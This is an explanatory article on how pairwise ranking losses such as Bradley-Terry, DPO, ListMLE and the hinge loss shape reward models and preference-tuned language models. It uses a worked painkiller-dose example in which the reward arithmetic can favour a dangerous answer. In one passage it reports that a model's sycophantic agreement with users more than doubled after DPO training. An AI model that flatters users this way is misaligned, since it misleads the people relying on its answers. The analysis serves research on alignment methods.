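# What pairwise ranking objectives assume about human values

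## From ranking documents to ranking answers

Preference tuning is a late stage in training a language model, in which developers adjust it to human judgments about its answers. Annotators read two or more responses to the same prompt and record which they think are better. An algorithm then changes the model so that it produces the favoured kind of response more often. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained its InstructGPT models this way on rankings of model outputs. Evaluators preferred the responses of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

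The algorithm uses a loss function to turn recorded judgments into changes in the model. This formula gives a large number when the model's scores disagree with the judgments and a small one when they agree, and training adjusts the model to lower that number. Most of the loss functions in preference tuning come from web search, where researchers wanted a machine to learn which documents belong at the top of the page. Preference tuning adopted these formulas with little change, along with their assumptions about what a human judgment means. An annotator who marks one answer as better may have found it slightly better or far better, or may have had no view and picked one because the form required a choice. The data looks the same in all three cases, so the formula determines whether training treats the judgment as a slight preference, a strong one, or none.

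### Learning to rank

Learning to rank is the branch of machine learning that puts items in order. It uses a set of queries, a list of documents for each query, and relevance labels that record how well a document answers the query. Burges, Shaked and colleagues (2005), in *Learning to Rank using Gradient Descent*, used 17,004 queries to a commercial search engine, each with up to 1,000 documents. For each query, human judges had rated one or more documents from 1 (a poor match) to 5 (an excellent one), and unrated documents counted as 0. Learning to rank compares documents only with others returned for the same query, so a page about tax law returned for one search is never compared with a page about football returned for another.

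The system uses these data to learn a scoring function, which takes a query and a document and returns a number. The search engine then scores every candidate and sorts them. A model could instead be trained to compare two documents directly and pick the better one, but Burges and colleagues ruled that out as too slow for many applications. So each document gets its own score, and the scores always form a consistent order, even where the human judgments behind them run in a circle (A over B, B over C, C over A). In search, this was a reasonable tradeoff for speed. Preference tuning treats the same single number as the measure of how good an answer is, which is a much larger claim.

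*Listwise Approach to Learning to Rank* (Xia, Liu and colleagues, 2008) groups loss functions for this task into three families. A pointwise loss uses one document at a time and trains the model to predict its label. A pairwise loss uses two documents for the same query and trains the model to rank the better one first. A listwise loss uses the whole ranked list as one training example.

Three methods from the 2000s matter for later work. *Optimizing Search Engines using Clickthrough Data* (Joachims, 2002) presented RankSVM, a pairwise method that learns from users' clicks and penalises the model unless the better document scores at least 1 point higher than the other. RankNet (Burges et al., 2005) is also pairwise, but it replaces the fixed gap with a smooth curve that converts the difference between two scores into a probability. *Learning to Rank* (Cao, Qin et al., 2007) proposed ListNet,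 which converts the labels and scores of a whole list into two probability distributions and trains the model to make them similar. Cao and colleagues objected to pairs because ranking is a prediction about a list. A plain pairwise loss treats a mistake between the first and second results the same as one between the 900th and 901st, which users are unlikely to see.

### Rewards and the Bradley-Terry model

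For language models, the prompt replaces the query and the responses replace the documents. Suppose someone asks for the maximum daily dose of a common painkiller, and the model produces three responses. Response A gives the right figure in one plain sentence. Response B gives the same figure in polished, well-organised prose. Response C reads as smoothly as B, but its figure is dangerously high.

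An annotator compares B with A and picks B. To learn from that choice, the training needs some account of how such choices come about, and the usual one is a model of paired comparisons that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that every response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a reward $r(x,y)$, a single number, and that the chance of choosing one response over another depends only on the reward difference:

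$$P(B \text{ over } A) = \sigma\big(r(x,B) - r(x,A)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The function $\sigma$ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1. If two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being chosen. A reward difference of 1 gives the higher-reward response a 73% chance, and a difference of 2 gives it an 88% chance. Since only differences count, adding 10 to the reward of every response doesn't change these probabilities.

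The model also ties comparisons to one another. If annotators choose B over A 60% of the time, and A over a fourth response D 60% of the time, the model implies that they would choose B over D about 69% of the time, because the two reward differences add up. Predicting that rate without asking annotators to compare B and D reduces the data needed, but it relies on the substantive assumption that people's choices fit this pattern.

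In practice the rewards are unknown and the choices are known, so the training runs the formula backwards and looks for rewards that make the recorded choices likely. The pairwise logistic loss does this. For a chosen response $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$ it is

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

If the chosen response's reward is 2 higher than the rejected one's, the loss is 0.13. If it is 2 lower, the loss is 2.13, and training makes a large update toward reversing the order.

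RankNet's loss is the same formula with one addition, a target probability $\bar P$ that the first document in a pair should rank higher. Burges and colleagues wrote the loss for a score difference $d$ as $-\bar P d + \log(1+e^{d})$. When the target is 1, meaning that the first document certainly belongs on top, this reduces to $\log(1+e^{-d})$, which equals $-\log\sigma(d)$. Their version also allowed other targets, such as one half for two documents that deserve the same rank. The usual loss for language models keeps only the case where the target is 1. Burges and colleagues thought Bradley and Terry's assumption of fixed underlying strengths was too restrictive for their purposes, because no such strengths can reproduce even a simple ranking in which A certainly beats B and B certainly beats C.

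### From a reward model to a tuned model

A reward model is a network, usually a language model with a modified output, that takes a prompt and a response and returns the reward. Developers train it with the pairwise logistic loss on annotators' choices. They then tune the language model to produce responses with high rewards, while holding it near the reference model, which is the model as it stood before preference tuning. Formally, the tuned model $\pi$ should maximise

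$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

Here KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the tuned model's probabilities have moved from those of the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes that movement. The penalty is included because a reward model is only an estimate, and a language model optimized against it without constraint tends to produce text that scores well but reads badly.

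This objective has an exact solution. The best model takes the reference model's probability for each response, multiplies it by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one:

$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The term $Z(x)$ is the rescaling factor, and it depends on the prompt alone.

The solution shows how preference tuning differs from search, even though the two share formulas. A search engine uses scores only to sort documents, so any scores that give the right order will do. In a tuned language model, the size of the reward difference also affects how often each response appears. Say that annotators choose a polished answer B over a plain answer A six times in ten. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the reward difference is then $\log(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.41. With $\beta$ at 0.1, a model that used to produce A and B equally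 often will, at the optimum, produce B about 58 times as often as A. Real training seldom reaches the exact optimum, and a larger $\beta$ weakens the effect, but the loss's assumptions about the size of a preference still affect the model's behaviour.

### Direct preference optimization

Training a reward model and then a language model against it is laborious. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip the first model. Their method, DPO, starts from the exact solution above and solves it for the reward:

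$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi^*(y|x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x) + \log Z(x)\big]$$

The last term is hard to compute, since it sums over every possible response. But it is the same for all responses to one prompt, and the Bradley-Terry model uses only differences, so it cancels. What remains is the implicit reward, $\beta$ times the logarithm of the ratio between the tuned model's probability for the response and the reference model's. With $\pi_\theta$ for the language model in training, it is

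$$\hat r(y) = \beta \log\big(\pi_\theta(y|x) \,/\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\big)$$

Put that into the pairwise logistic loss and the result is the DPO loss, which trains the language model directly on the annotators' choices:

$$-\log \sigma\big(\hat r(y_w) - \hat r(y_l)\big)$$

Before training starts, the two models are identical, so every implicit reward is zero. If the tuned model comes to give response B twice its old probability, then with $\beta$ at 0.1 the implicit reward of B is about 0.07. To reach an implicit reward of 1, the probability would have to grow by a factor of about 22,000. Small increases per token can add up to that, because a response's probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens (words or pieces of words). Over 200 tokens, a rise of about 5% in each is enough.

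Because the term cancels, implicit rewards can be compared only between responses to the same prompt, much as search scores can be compared only within one query. They can't show whether the answer about the painkiller is better than an answer about tax law.

### The same losses under different names

Once the implicit reward replaces the search engine's score, any ranking loss can tune a language model. *LiPO* (Liu, Qin and colleagues, 2024) built a framework on this idea at Google and showed that several separately named methods were ranking losses search researchers already knew. DPO, for example, is a special case of RankNet's loss, which sums $\log(1+e^{-d})$ over all pairs in which one item has a higher label than the other, where $d$ is the higher-labelled item's score minus the other's. With two responses and a clear winner, there is only one such pair, and its term is the DPO loss.

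The same substitution turns RankSVM's hinge loss, which falls to zero once the score difference reaches 1, into a variant of SLiC (sequence likelihood calibration), an earlier alternative to reinforcement learning. Unlike the original SLiC, this later variant measures probabilities against the reference model and has no extra regularising term.

For longer lists the counterpart is ListMLE, the method that Xia and colleagues introduced in 2008. It rests on the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to rankings by treating a ranking as a series of choices: pick the best response, then the best of those left, and so on. For the ranking B, A, C, with rewards $r_A$, $r_B$ and $r_C$, the probability is

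$$\frac{e^{r_B}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}+e^{r_C}} \times \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_C}}$$

ListMLE minimises the negative logarithm of this quantity. With implicit rewards, it is the listwise form of DPO and also the loss in PRO (preference ranking optimization). In the table, $d$ is the score of the better item minus the score of the worse one.

| Loss in search | What the training minimises | Name in preference tuning |
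|---|---|---|
| Pairwise hinge (RankSVM, 2002) | $\max(0,\,1-d)$ | SLiC, normalised variant, with two responses |
| Pairwise logistic (RankNet, 2005) | $\log(1+e^{-d})$ | DPO, with two responses |
| Softmax cross-entropy (ListNet, 2007) | Mismatch between the distribution from the labels and the one from the scores | NCE (noise contrastive alignment) |
| List likelihood (ListMLE, 2008) | Negative log of the Plackett-Luce probability of the ranking | Listwise DPO; PRO |

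In *LLM Alignment as Retriever Optimization*, Jin, Yoon and colleagues (2025) extend the comparison from losses to whole systems. Many search systems use a fast retriever to collect candidates and a slower reranker to examine each one together with the query and put them in order. In their mapping, the language model is the retriever, since it finds likely responses among all possible ones, and the reward model is the reranker. They concede that generating text token by token differs from fetching a stored passage. They also present each loss beside the assumption about the probability of a human judgment from which it follows. Bradley-Terry leads to DPO, and Plackett-Luce leads to the list likelihood. On this reading, developers who choose a loss are also choosing a theory of how annotators judge, whether or not they think of it that way.

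### What a loss can assume

One place the theory can go wrong is in a single person's judgment. Bradley-Terry treats that judgment as a noisy comparison of two fixed qualities. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026), a survey of preference-tuning methods, points out that real preferences can form a cycle when different attributes decide different comparisons. In the painkiller question, an annotator might choose B over A for its polish, then choose C over B because C's smooth prose hides a wrong figure. But when comparing C with A, where there is little to look at except the figure, the same annotator may notice the discrepancy and choose A. Each choice is understandable, but no three rewards can reproduce the pattern.

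Pairwise objectives also assume that a binary label captures enough of the annotator's judgment. A form with two buttons records a choice about style the same way as a choice that may concern someone's health. Adding an "about the same" button or a scale would preserve more of the judgment, but the loss may still discard the extra information. DPO and SLiC differ in the shape of their penalty, but both need only the reward difference and which answer won, so anything else the annotator recorded has no effect on training.

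A reward model also combines several people's choices into one score. If six choices in ten favor B over A, the annotators might all waver between the two, or six might always want polish and four always want the plain sentence. The pairwise logistic loss fits the same reward difference in both cases, and by the arithmetic above, the tuned model may almost stop producing A in either. Raheja and Pochhi cite a result that pairwise choices alone cannot reveal such hidden groups, and that identifying them requires rankings of three or more responses. A developer who pools the choices has therefore adopted a rule for settling disagreements, much as if the annotators had voted.

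In practice, one can check these assumptions by asking four questions about any loss and the data behind it. Can two responses tie, so that an annotator who cares only about the figure may call A and B equally good? Does preference strength count, so that choosing B over C weighs more than choosing B over A? Does the training account for position bias, the effect of where a response appeared on the screen? Joachims warned in 2002 that users click less on links low in a list, however relevant they are. If the annotator grades the responses, say 4 for A, 5 for B and 1 for C, does the training use the distances between the grades or only their order?

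## Pairwise logistic loss in reward models and DPO

The pairwise logistic loss uses only which response annotators preferred, but training with it produces reward differences of many sizes, and those sizes determine how far tuning moves the model. The sizes come from how consistently annotators choose one response over the other, which can differ greatly from how much the choice matters.

### From InstructGPT to current practice

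For InstructGPT's reward model, annotators ranked between four and nine responses to each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine responses contains 36 pairs, and *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* averages the loss over all of them. Pairs from one ranking overlap heavily. When OpenAI's researchers shuffled them into the dataset as separate examples, the reward model overfitted in a single pass, so they kept each prompt's pairs together. Two annotators agreed on about 73% of comparisons. The reward model predicted annotators' choices with 72% accuracy for those whose rankings it was trained on and 70% for others.

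The loss is still widely used. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) calls it the default objective for reward models that learn from pairs. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) applies it to preference data that often come from AI judges. In *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a project to improve a chat model in production, reward models built on Llama 3.1 70B learn from pairs under the Bradley-Terry model, and their scores guide the reinforcement learning. DPO is also still used, usually as one stage among several. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a DPO stage for a family of open models, and *Limite 1B* (2026) describes one pass of DPO on a model already trained to imitate a larger one.

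Limite's developers divide the implicit reward by the length of the response, and *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) does the same for an earlier Olmo model, with $\beta$ at 5. For a response of 200 tokens, this is equivalent to a $\beta$ of 0.025 on the whole response, so $\beta$ values from the length-normalized and standard versions aren't comparable. The loss keeps its logistic shape, but its minimum no longer matches the exact solution from which DPO was derived.

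Other developers have dropped the single-number reward model. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) replaces it with written rubrics and a generative reward model, which is a language model that reasons about a response before scoring it. For *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), Nvidia also chose a generative reward model, citing evidence that such models generalize better than Bradley-Terry ones and are harder to exploit. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) follows the same approach. According to the *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), Mellum 2's developers trained only on tasks that a program can check, so they needed no reward model. Which type of reward model works better seems to depend on its size. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) found single-number models stronger at 7 to 8 billion parameters, but generative ones improved much more as they grew to 32 billion.

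### How the loss sets the reward difference

Let $d$ be the reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. The loss is $-\log\sigma(d)$, and its slope is

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial d}\big[-\log\sigma(d)\big] = -\big(1-\sigma(d)\big)$$

Each comparison pushes the two rewards apart with strength $1-\sigma(d)$, the probability the model assigns to the wrong outcome. This strength is 0.5 when the rewards are equal, 0.12 when the chosen response is ahead by 2, and 0.88 when it is behind by 2. *OR Else* (2026) notes that the loss at equal rewards is $\log 2$, or about 0.69.

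In DPO the same weight multiplies a change in the language model itself. With $d$ now the chosen response's implicit reward minus the rejected one's, the gradient for one pair is

$$-\beta\,\big(1-\sigma(d)\big)\,\nabla_\theta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w|x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l|x)}$$

Each training step against this gradient raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one. Experiments in *Direct Preference Optimization* suggest that the language model can degenerate without the weight in the gradient.

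Now suppose that many annotators judge the same two responses, and a share $p$ of them picks the first. Call $p$ the choice share, and let $d$ be the first response's reward minus the second's. The average loss is

$$-p\log\sigma(d)-(1-p)\log\big(1-\sigma(d)\big)$$

and its slope simplifies to $\sigma(d)-p$. The slope is zero when the predicted share equals the observed one, which gives

$$d = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

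The loss is minimized when the reward difference $d$ equals the log-odds of the choice share, and this minimum is unique because $\sigma(d)$ always rises with $d$. A share of 60% gives a reward difference of 0.41, and a share of 99% gives 4.6. Training therefore treats the second preference as about eleven times as strong as the first.

Since the loss depends only on differences between rewards, minimizing it determines the rewards only up to a constant for each prompt. *Direct Preference Optimization* proves that adding such a constant doesn't change the optimal tuned model. OpenAI's researchers set a zero point by shifting all rewards so that responses written by their annotators averaged zero. This gives a convenient scale, but the comparisons still can't show whether the responses to a given prompt are all good or all dangerous, because the loss is the same in both cases if annotators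 choose between the responses in the same proportions. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) advises against reading a reward as an absolute measure of value.

### A typo and a wrong dose

Annotators might compare two pairs of answers to the earlier question about the maximum daily dose of a painkiller. In the first pair, both answers are correct and identical except that one has a misspelled word. In the second, one answer gives the right dose and the other gives ten times that dose. If 99% of annotators pick the better answer in each pair, both reward differences are 4.6. Fixing the typo then counts as much as removing an error that could kill someone, because annotators are equally consistent about both.

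The problem can be worse when a dangerous error is hard to spot. Suppose the wrong dose is only somewhat too high, so many annotators miss it and the correct answer wins just 70% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the correct answer's reward is then only 0.85 higher than the dangerous answer's, whereas correcting the typo raises the reward by 4.6. The dangerous answer therefore has a reward 3.75 higher than the safe answer with the typo, and the model predicts that annotators would choose it over the safe one 98% of the time. Annotators who compared those two answers directly might well choose differently, but the reward model can reach this conclusion without any such comparisons in its training data.

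*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) sets out conditions under which the share of annotators who choose a response can be read as preference strength. The conditions are that every response has a fixed true value, and that each annotator adds a personal bias to that value and picks whichever response comes out higher. The difference between an annotator's two biases must also follow a logistic distribution, with the same spread for every pair of responses. If all this holds, a larger gap in value produces a larger majority, because fewer annotators have biases that differ enough to outweigh the gap.

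The loss assumes that annotators' judgments vary equally in every comparison, which is probably false in the painkiller example. Almost no one prefers misspelled words, so nearly all annotators choose the correctly spelled answer even if the difference in value is tiny. Their judgments about whether a dose is plausible vary much more, because they depend on what each annotator knows. The loss treats near-unanimous choices the same whether they come from a large difference in value or from little variation in judgment.

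Even the relative sizes of the differences depend on the assumed distribution of the biases. Sun and colleagues also work out the version with a normal distribution, which the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed in 1927. Under that model, shares of 60% and 99% give differences of 0.25 and 2.33. The ratio between them is about nine, compared with eleven in the logistic version, and a choice between two buttons can't show which ratio is right.

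### One label for each pair

The argument so far has treated the choice share as known, but it usually isn't, because most datasets contain a single verdict on each pair. Sun and colleagues contrast these datasets with public leaderboards where users compare chatbots. One leaderboard had collected 1.7 million comparisons among 130 models, an average of more than 26,000 per model, which is plenty for estimating one score per model. A typical preference dataset has $N$ responses, each appearing once, and therefore only $N/2$ comparisons. That is too few to estimate a separate score for each response, which takes at least on the order of $N\log N$ random comparisons.

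A reward model gets around the shortage by generalizing. It computes each reward from features of the text, so responses with similar features get similar rewards. Suppose a dataset has 10,000 pairs, each judged once, in which a polished answer faces an equally accurate plain one, and the polished answer wins 6,000 times. If polish is the only difference the network picks up, it will learn to reward the polished answer about 0.41 more than the plain one. The 60% share now applies to a whole class of comparisons, and the network determines which comparisons are in that class. If it fails to distinguish a harmless rounding of a dose from a dangerous one, both get the same average reward difference.

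Sun and colleagues prove that, given enough data and a sufficiently smooth true reward, a neural network's predicted choice shares approach the real ones. In the conference version of the same work, *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment* (2025), they show that converting shares into rewards is harder when the shares are close to 0% or 100%. Moving from 50% to 51% changes the reward difference by 0.04, while moving from 98% to 99% changes it by 0.7. A small error in predicting a near-unanimous choice therefore becomes a large error in the apparent strength of the preference. They recommend comparing responses that are fairly close in quality.

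A reward model's accuracy also depends on which pairs the developer collects. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, trained simple reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets and tested them on one common set of comparisons. Another reward model supplied the correct answers, so accuracy here measures agreement with that model, not with people. The model trained on HH-RLHF, a dataset that leans towards safety questions, produced reward differences that averaged 10.8 and ordered 74% of the test pairs correctly. The model trained on SHP produced smaller differences, averaging 8.8, but ordered 78% correctly because its training pairs covered more of the variation that mattered in the test. A reward model can therefore produce larger differences than another and still be wrong more often.

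Another difficulty is that a pair with a single label has a recorded choice share of 100%, as if the verdict were unanimous. The log-odds of 100% are infinite, so the loss for such a pair has no minimum, and a larger reward difference always lowers it. The slope shrinks quickly in size, to 0.01 at a difference of 4.6, but never reaches zero. The 73% agreement rate for InstructGPT suggests how misleading the recorded certainty can be. If every pair had the same choice share, that rate would correspond to a share of about 84% and a reward difference of 1.6.

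What stops the growth in practice is everything outside the formula. Conflicting labels on similar pairs pull the other way, the network has limited capacity, and developers stop training. In DPO the risk is greater, because the reward difference is a statement about the language model's own probabilities. Raheja and Pochhi point out that DPO's tie to the reference model holds at the exact solution and doesn't restrain the steps on the way there. With unanimous labels, that solution lies at infinity whatever the value of $\beta$. (IPO, a related method, replaces the logistic curve with a squared loss that aims for a finite difference.)

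The difference rises when the chosen response becomes more likely, but also when both responses become less likely and the rejected one falls faster. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, cite a 2024 analysis by Fisch and colleagues in which the implicit rewards tend towards infinity and even preferred responses often end up with a probability near zero. The probability they lose goes to text that no annotator has judged. *Olmo 3* reports a practical version of the problem, in which performance on other tasks declines past a certain amount of preference tuning.

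### From choice share to model behaviour

If the choice shares were known exactly and DPO reached its minimum, the tuned model would follow a simple rule. Let $p$ be the true probability that annotators choose $y_1$ over $y_2$. Substituting the log-odds into the exact solution for the tuned model gives

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1|x)}{\pi^*(y_2|x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2|x)}\times\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

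The tuned model starts from the reference model's ratio and multiplies it by the odds of the choice, raised to the power $1/\beta$.

| Choice share | Reward difference | Factor with $\beta=1$ | Factor with $\beta=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 60% | 0.41 | 1.5 | 58 |
| 90% | 2.2 | 9 | 3.5 billion |
| 99% | 4.6 | 99 | 90 billion billion |

When $\beta$ is 1 and the reference model gives both answers equally often, the tuned model reproduces the annotators' split, giving the first answer 60% of the time if 60% of them chose it. Smaller values of $\beta$ exaggerate the split. In the typo example, even with $\beta$ at 1, a model that used to give the two inferior answers equally often would now give the slightly excessive dose about 42 times as often as the safe answer with a misspelled word.

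The reference model can favour the response that most annotators reject. Suppose it produces a plain answer 100 times as often as a polished one, and 60% of annotators prefer the polished one. With $\beta$ at 0.1, tuning multiplies the polished answer's odds by 58, so the tuned model still gives the plain answer 1.7 times as often. Yang and colleagues argue that DPO wrongly assumes such cases don't occur, and that when they do, it optimises a different objective from reinforcement learning with a reward model. With exact choice shares, though, both methods arrive at the same ratio, and the remaining tilt towards the plain answer is a result of the KL penalty. Their warning is more useful for finite training, because DPO's loss measures movement away from the reference model and can fall steadily while the model continues to favour the response that annotators rejected.

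### Preferences that no reward can fit

All of this supposes that some set of rewards reproduces the choice shares. Pukdee and colleagues ask when that is true, starting from the data instead of from an assumed reward. They imagine each training example as a prompt with a winner and a loser. If, for any given prompt, the winner comes from one pool of responses and the loser comes independently from another, the Bradley-Terry model fits exactly. The reward of a response is then

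$$r(x,y)=\log\frac{p_+(y|x)}{p_-(y|x)}$$

where $p_+$ is its probability among winners and $p_-$ its probability among losers. A response that is three times as common among winners has a reward of $\log 3$, or 1.1. They also prove a converse: whenever Bradley-Terry fits a set of choice shares, some pair of independent pools would produce those same shares.

A developer can meet this condition deliberately by taking every chosen response from a strong model and every rejected one from a weak model. Under the formula, the reward then measures how much more likely the strong model is than the weak one to write the text. Accuracy may contribute to this difference, but so may any other trait that distinguishes the two models. A good statistical fit is therefore no evidence that the reward tracks what people value.

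Something similar may have happened with Olmo 3, whose preference data included 125,000 pairs labelled by a heuristic and another 125,000 labelled by GPT-4.1. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) measured how often the 7-billion-parameter version agreed with users to please them. The rate more than doubled after the DPO stage. Training on the heuristic pairs alone gave a higher rate than training on the GPT-4.1 pairs alone.

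The condition is likely to fail for edited responses. If someone writes the winner by correcting the loser, you can predict the winner almost exactly from the loser, so the two are far from independent. Pukdee and colleagues name this case as a warning sign. Both painkiller comparisons above pair a flawed answer with its corrected version.

When no rewards fit, training still returns some. Pukdee and colleagues show that the average loss equals a constant plus

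$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,p\log\frac{p}{\sigma(d)}+(1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-\sigma(d)}\,\right]$$

The bracket is the KL divergence between the true choice share $p$ for a pair and the share $\sigma(d)$ that the rewards predict. The average weights each pair by how often it appears in the data. So training finds the set of choice shares closest to the true ones among those that rewards can produce, which statisticians call a KL projection.

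Suppose annotators compare three answers to another prompt, and 70% choose A over B, 70% choose B over C, and 70% choose C over A. Each answer wins one comparison and loses the other by the same margin, so the gradients on its reward cancel when all three rewards are equal. Because the loss is convex, this is the only solution, apart from adding a constant to all three rewards. The reward model therefore predicts 50% for every pair, as if the annotators were indifferent, even though they had a clear preference in each comparison. Tuning on these rewards would leave the proportions of A, B and C unchanged from the reference model.

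That result depends on all three pairs appearing equally often. If the dataset contains eight times as many comparisons of A with B as of either other pair, the fit changes even though the annotators' preferences are the same. A now has the highest reward, with C 0.34 below it and B 0.68 below it. The model predicts that annotators choose A over C 58% of the time, when they actually choose C 70% of the time. It also predicts that they prefer C to B, when they actually prefer B.

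Collecting more comparisons of the same kind doesn't remove the error that arises when people's choices don't fit the Bradley-Terry model. In a simulation, Pukdee and colleagues compared choices that fit the model with choices altered so that they didn't. The same set of rewards was the closest fit in both cases, and the learned rewards approached it as the number of comparisons grew from 128 to about 131,000. The average error in the predicted choice shares fell from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points where the model fit, but only from 10.2 to 6.6 points where it didn't.

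### Sensitivity to strong preferences

Even when the Bradley-Terry model fits, its predictions for pairs that nobody has compared can be fragile. *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (Xu and Kankanhalli, 2025) examines how a small change in one choice share affects another. Suppose annotators choose answer 1 over answer 2 99% of the time, but answer 2 over answer 3 only 2% of the time. The reward differences are 4.6 and −3.9, which add up to 0.7, so the model predicts that annotators would choose answer 1 over answer 3 about 67% of the time.

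Two training runs might learn slightly different values for the first share, such as 99.99% and 98.01%. The two models then make almost the same prediction for the training pair, but the first reward difference is 9.2 in one and 3.9 in the other. As a result, the first model predicts that answer 1 will be preferred to answer 3 99.5% of the time, while the second predicts 50%. (Xu and Kankanhalli print 96% instead of 99.5%, but their own formula gives 99.5%.)

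Xu and Kankanhalli's analysis covers any model in which the choice share depends smoothly on the difference between two scores, so replacing the logistic curve with a normal one wouldn't fix the problem. When the share is close to 0% or 100%, a tiny change in it always requires a large change in the score difference. Developers can preserve very strong preferences and accept this fragility, or soften them and lose some of the information. Xu and Kankanhalli suggest that preserving them may suit a model meant only to suppress unsafe behaviour in a narrow domain, while softening them may suit a general-purpose model.

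They also tested the effect on a real language model, using DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct on preferences among dogs, cats and birds. In each dataset the first animal beat the second 99% of the time, and no example compared the first with the third. The rate at which the second beat the third varied across datasets from 0% to 100% in steps of five points. A comparatively small change in this rate sometimes swung the model's preferences from nearly 0% to nearly 100%. Some swings happened outside the range where the theory predicts sensitivity, which the researchers tentatively attributed to biases already in the model and difficulties in training. The experiment therefore confirms that abrupt changes occur, but it is weaker evidence that the formula predicts where they occur.

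A dataset with one label per pair records every preference as 100%, however weak it is. The logistic loss on each pair keeps falling as the reward difference grows, so how large the difference gets before training stops depends on the learning rate, the number of passes and the random seed. The predictions for unseen pairs depend on these factors too.

### When the right order is enough

Sun and colleagues offer a defence that would make most of these problems harmless. They argue that developers use a reward model to find good responses, so it only has to put responses in the right order and doesn't need to predict choice shares accurately. If the learned reward is any increasing function of the true one, the best response stays the best, a property they call order consistency. The Bradley-Terry model is one convenient way to get this property, and an ordinary classifier that predicts whether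 a response won its comparison is another. They compared the two approaches in more than 12,000 training runs, covering six language models and two datasets, and found the classifiers an effective alternative.

The argument holds for best-of-n sampling, in which a language model writes several responses to one prompt and the user sees only the one the reward model scores highest. If the clean, correct painkiller answer gets a reward of 5, the dangerous answer 4 and the misspelled one 1, the user sees the first. The same happens if the rewards are 5, −1,000 and −1,001, because how far the other responses score below the top one doesn't affect which is shown.

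Even here, two conditions must hold. Annotators must choose the truly better response at least half the time, and more reliably as the gap in value grows. Sun and colleagues explicitly assume this. A correct order must also exist, which rules out cyclic preferences. The order among inferior responses also matters whenever the best one is missing from the sample. If the model produces only the dangerous answer and the safe one with the typo, a reward model that ranks the dangerous one higher will select it.

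Tuning under a KL penalty is different because the solution depends on the size of the reward differences. Suppose the reference model produces three responses equally often and $\beta$ is 1. Rewards of 0, 1 and 2 give them probabilities of 9%, 24% and 67%. Rewards of 0, 1 and 4 have the same order but give 2%, 5% and 94%. Both reward models are order-consistent, but the second-best response appears about five times as often under the first. DPO builds the same dependence into the language model from the start.

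The size of reward differences matters when one habit affects many prompts. A language model can't always tell which of its answers will be wrong, so training may have to settle on a general way of answering. Suppose that fluent, confident prose earns 1 more than cautious prose on nine medical questions out of ten, but conceals a wrong dose on the tenth. Annotators who see the error reject the confident answer 99% of the time, so its reward is 4.6 lower. Confident prose then gains an average of 0.44 per question, and training favours it. If the reward reflected the harm and put the loss at 100, confident prose would lose an average of 9.1 per question, and training would favour caution. The order of the two answers is the same on every question in both cases, so the rankings alone can't settle which style is better. An impossibility theorem for purely ordinal data, which underlies the CardinalPrefs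 experiment, generalises this point. The pairwise logistic loss still assigns a size to each reward difference, which it infers from how often annotators prefer one answer to the other.

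## Labels of preference strength in Nvidia's HelpSteer2

Developers can also set the strength of a preference directly instead of inferring it from choice shares. They can require the same gap between the two rewards in every pair, or they can ask annotators how much better the chosen response is and use the answer in the loss. HelpSteer2, a dataset Nvidia released in 2024, has both strength labels on pairs of responses and ratings of single responses, so researchers can compare several such losses on the same text.

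### One gap for every pair

RankSVM's hinge loss is $\max(0,1-d)$, where $d$ is the reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. While $d$ is below 1, each pair pushes the rewards apart with the same force, whether the order is wrong by 5 or right by 0.5. Once $d$ reaches 1, the pair has no further effect unless training on other pairs pulls $d$ back below 1. Under the logistic loss, a pair with a single label keeps pushing the rewards apart however large $d$ becomes.

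The cost is that the size of a majority no longer matters. If a share $p$ of annotators picks the first response, the average hinge loss for differences between −1 and 1 is

$$p(1-d)+(1-p)(1+d)=1-(2p-1)\,d$$

If a majority prefers the first response, the average hinge loss falls as $d$ rises to 1. Above 1, only the minority's judgments contribute to the loss, and it rises again. Training therefore moves the difference to exactly 1, whether the majority is 51% or 99%. When many annotators missed the wrong dose in the painkiller comparisons, the logistic loss made the typo more than five times as important as the dose. The hinge loss makes them equally important, as it would with any two majorities.

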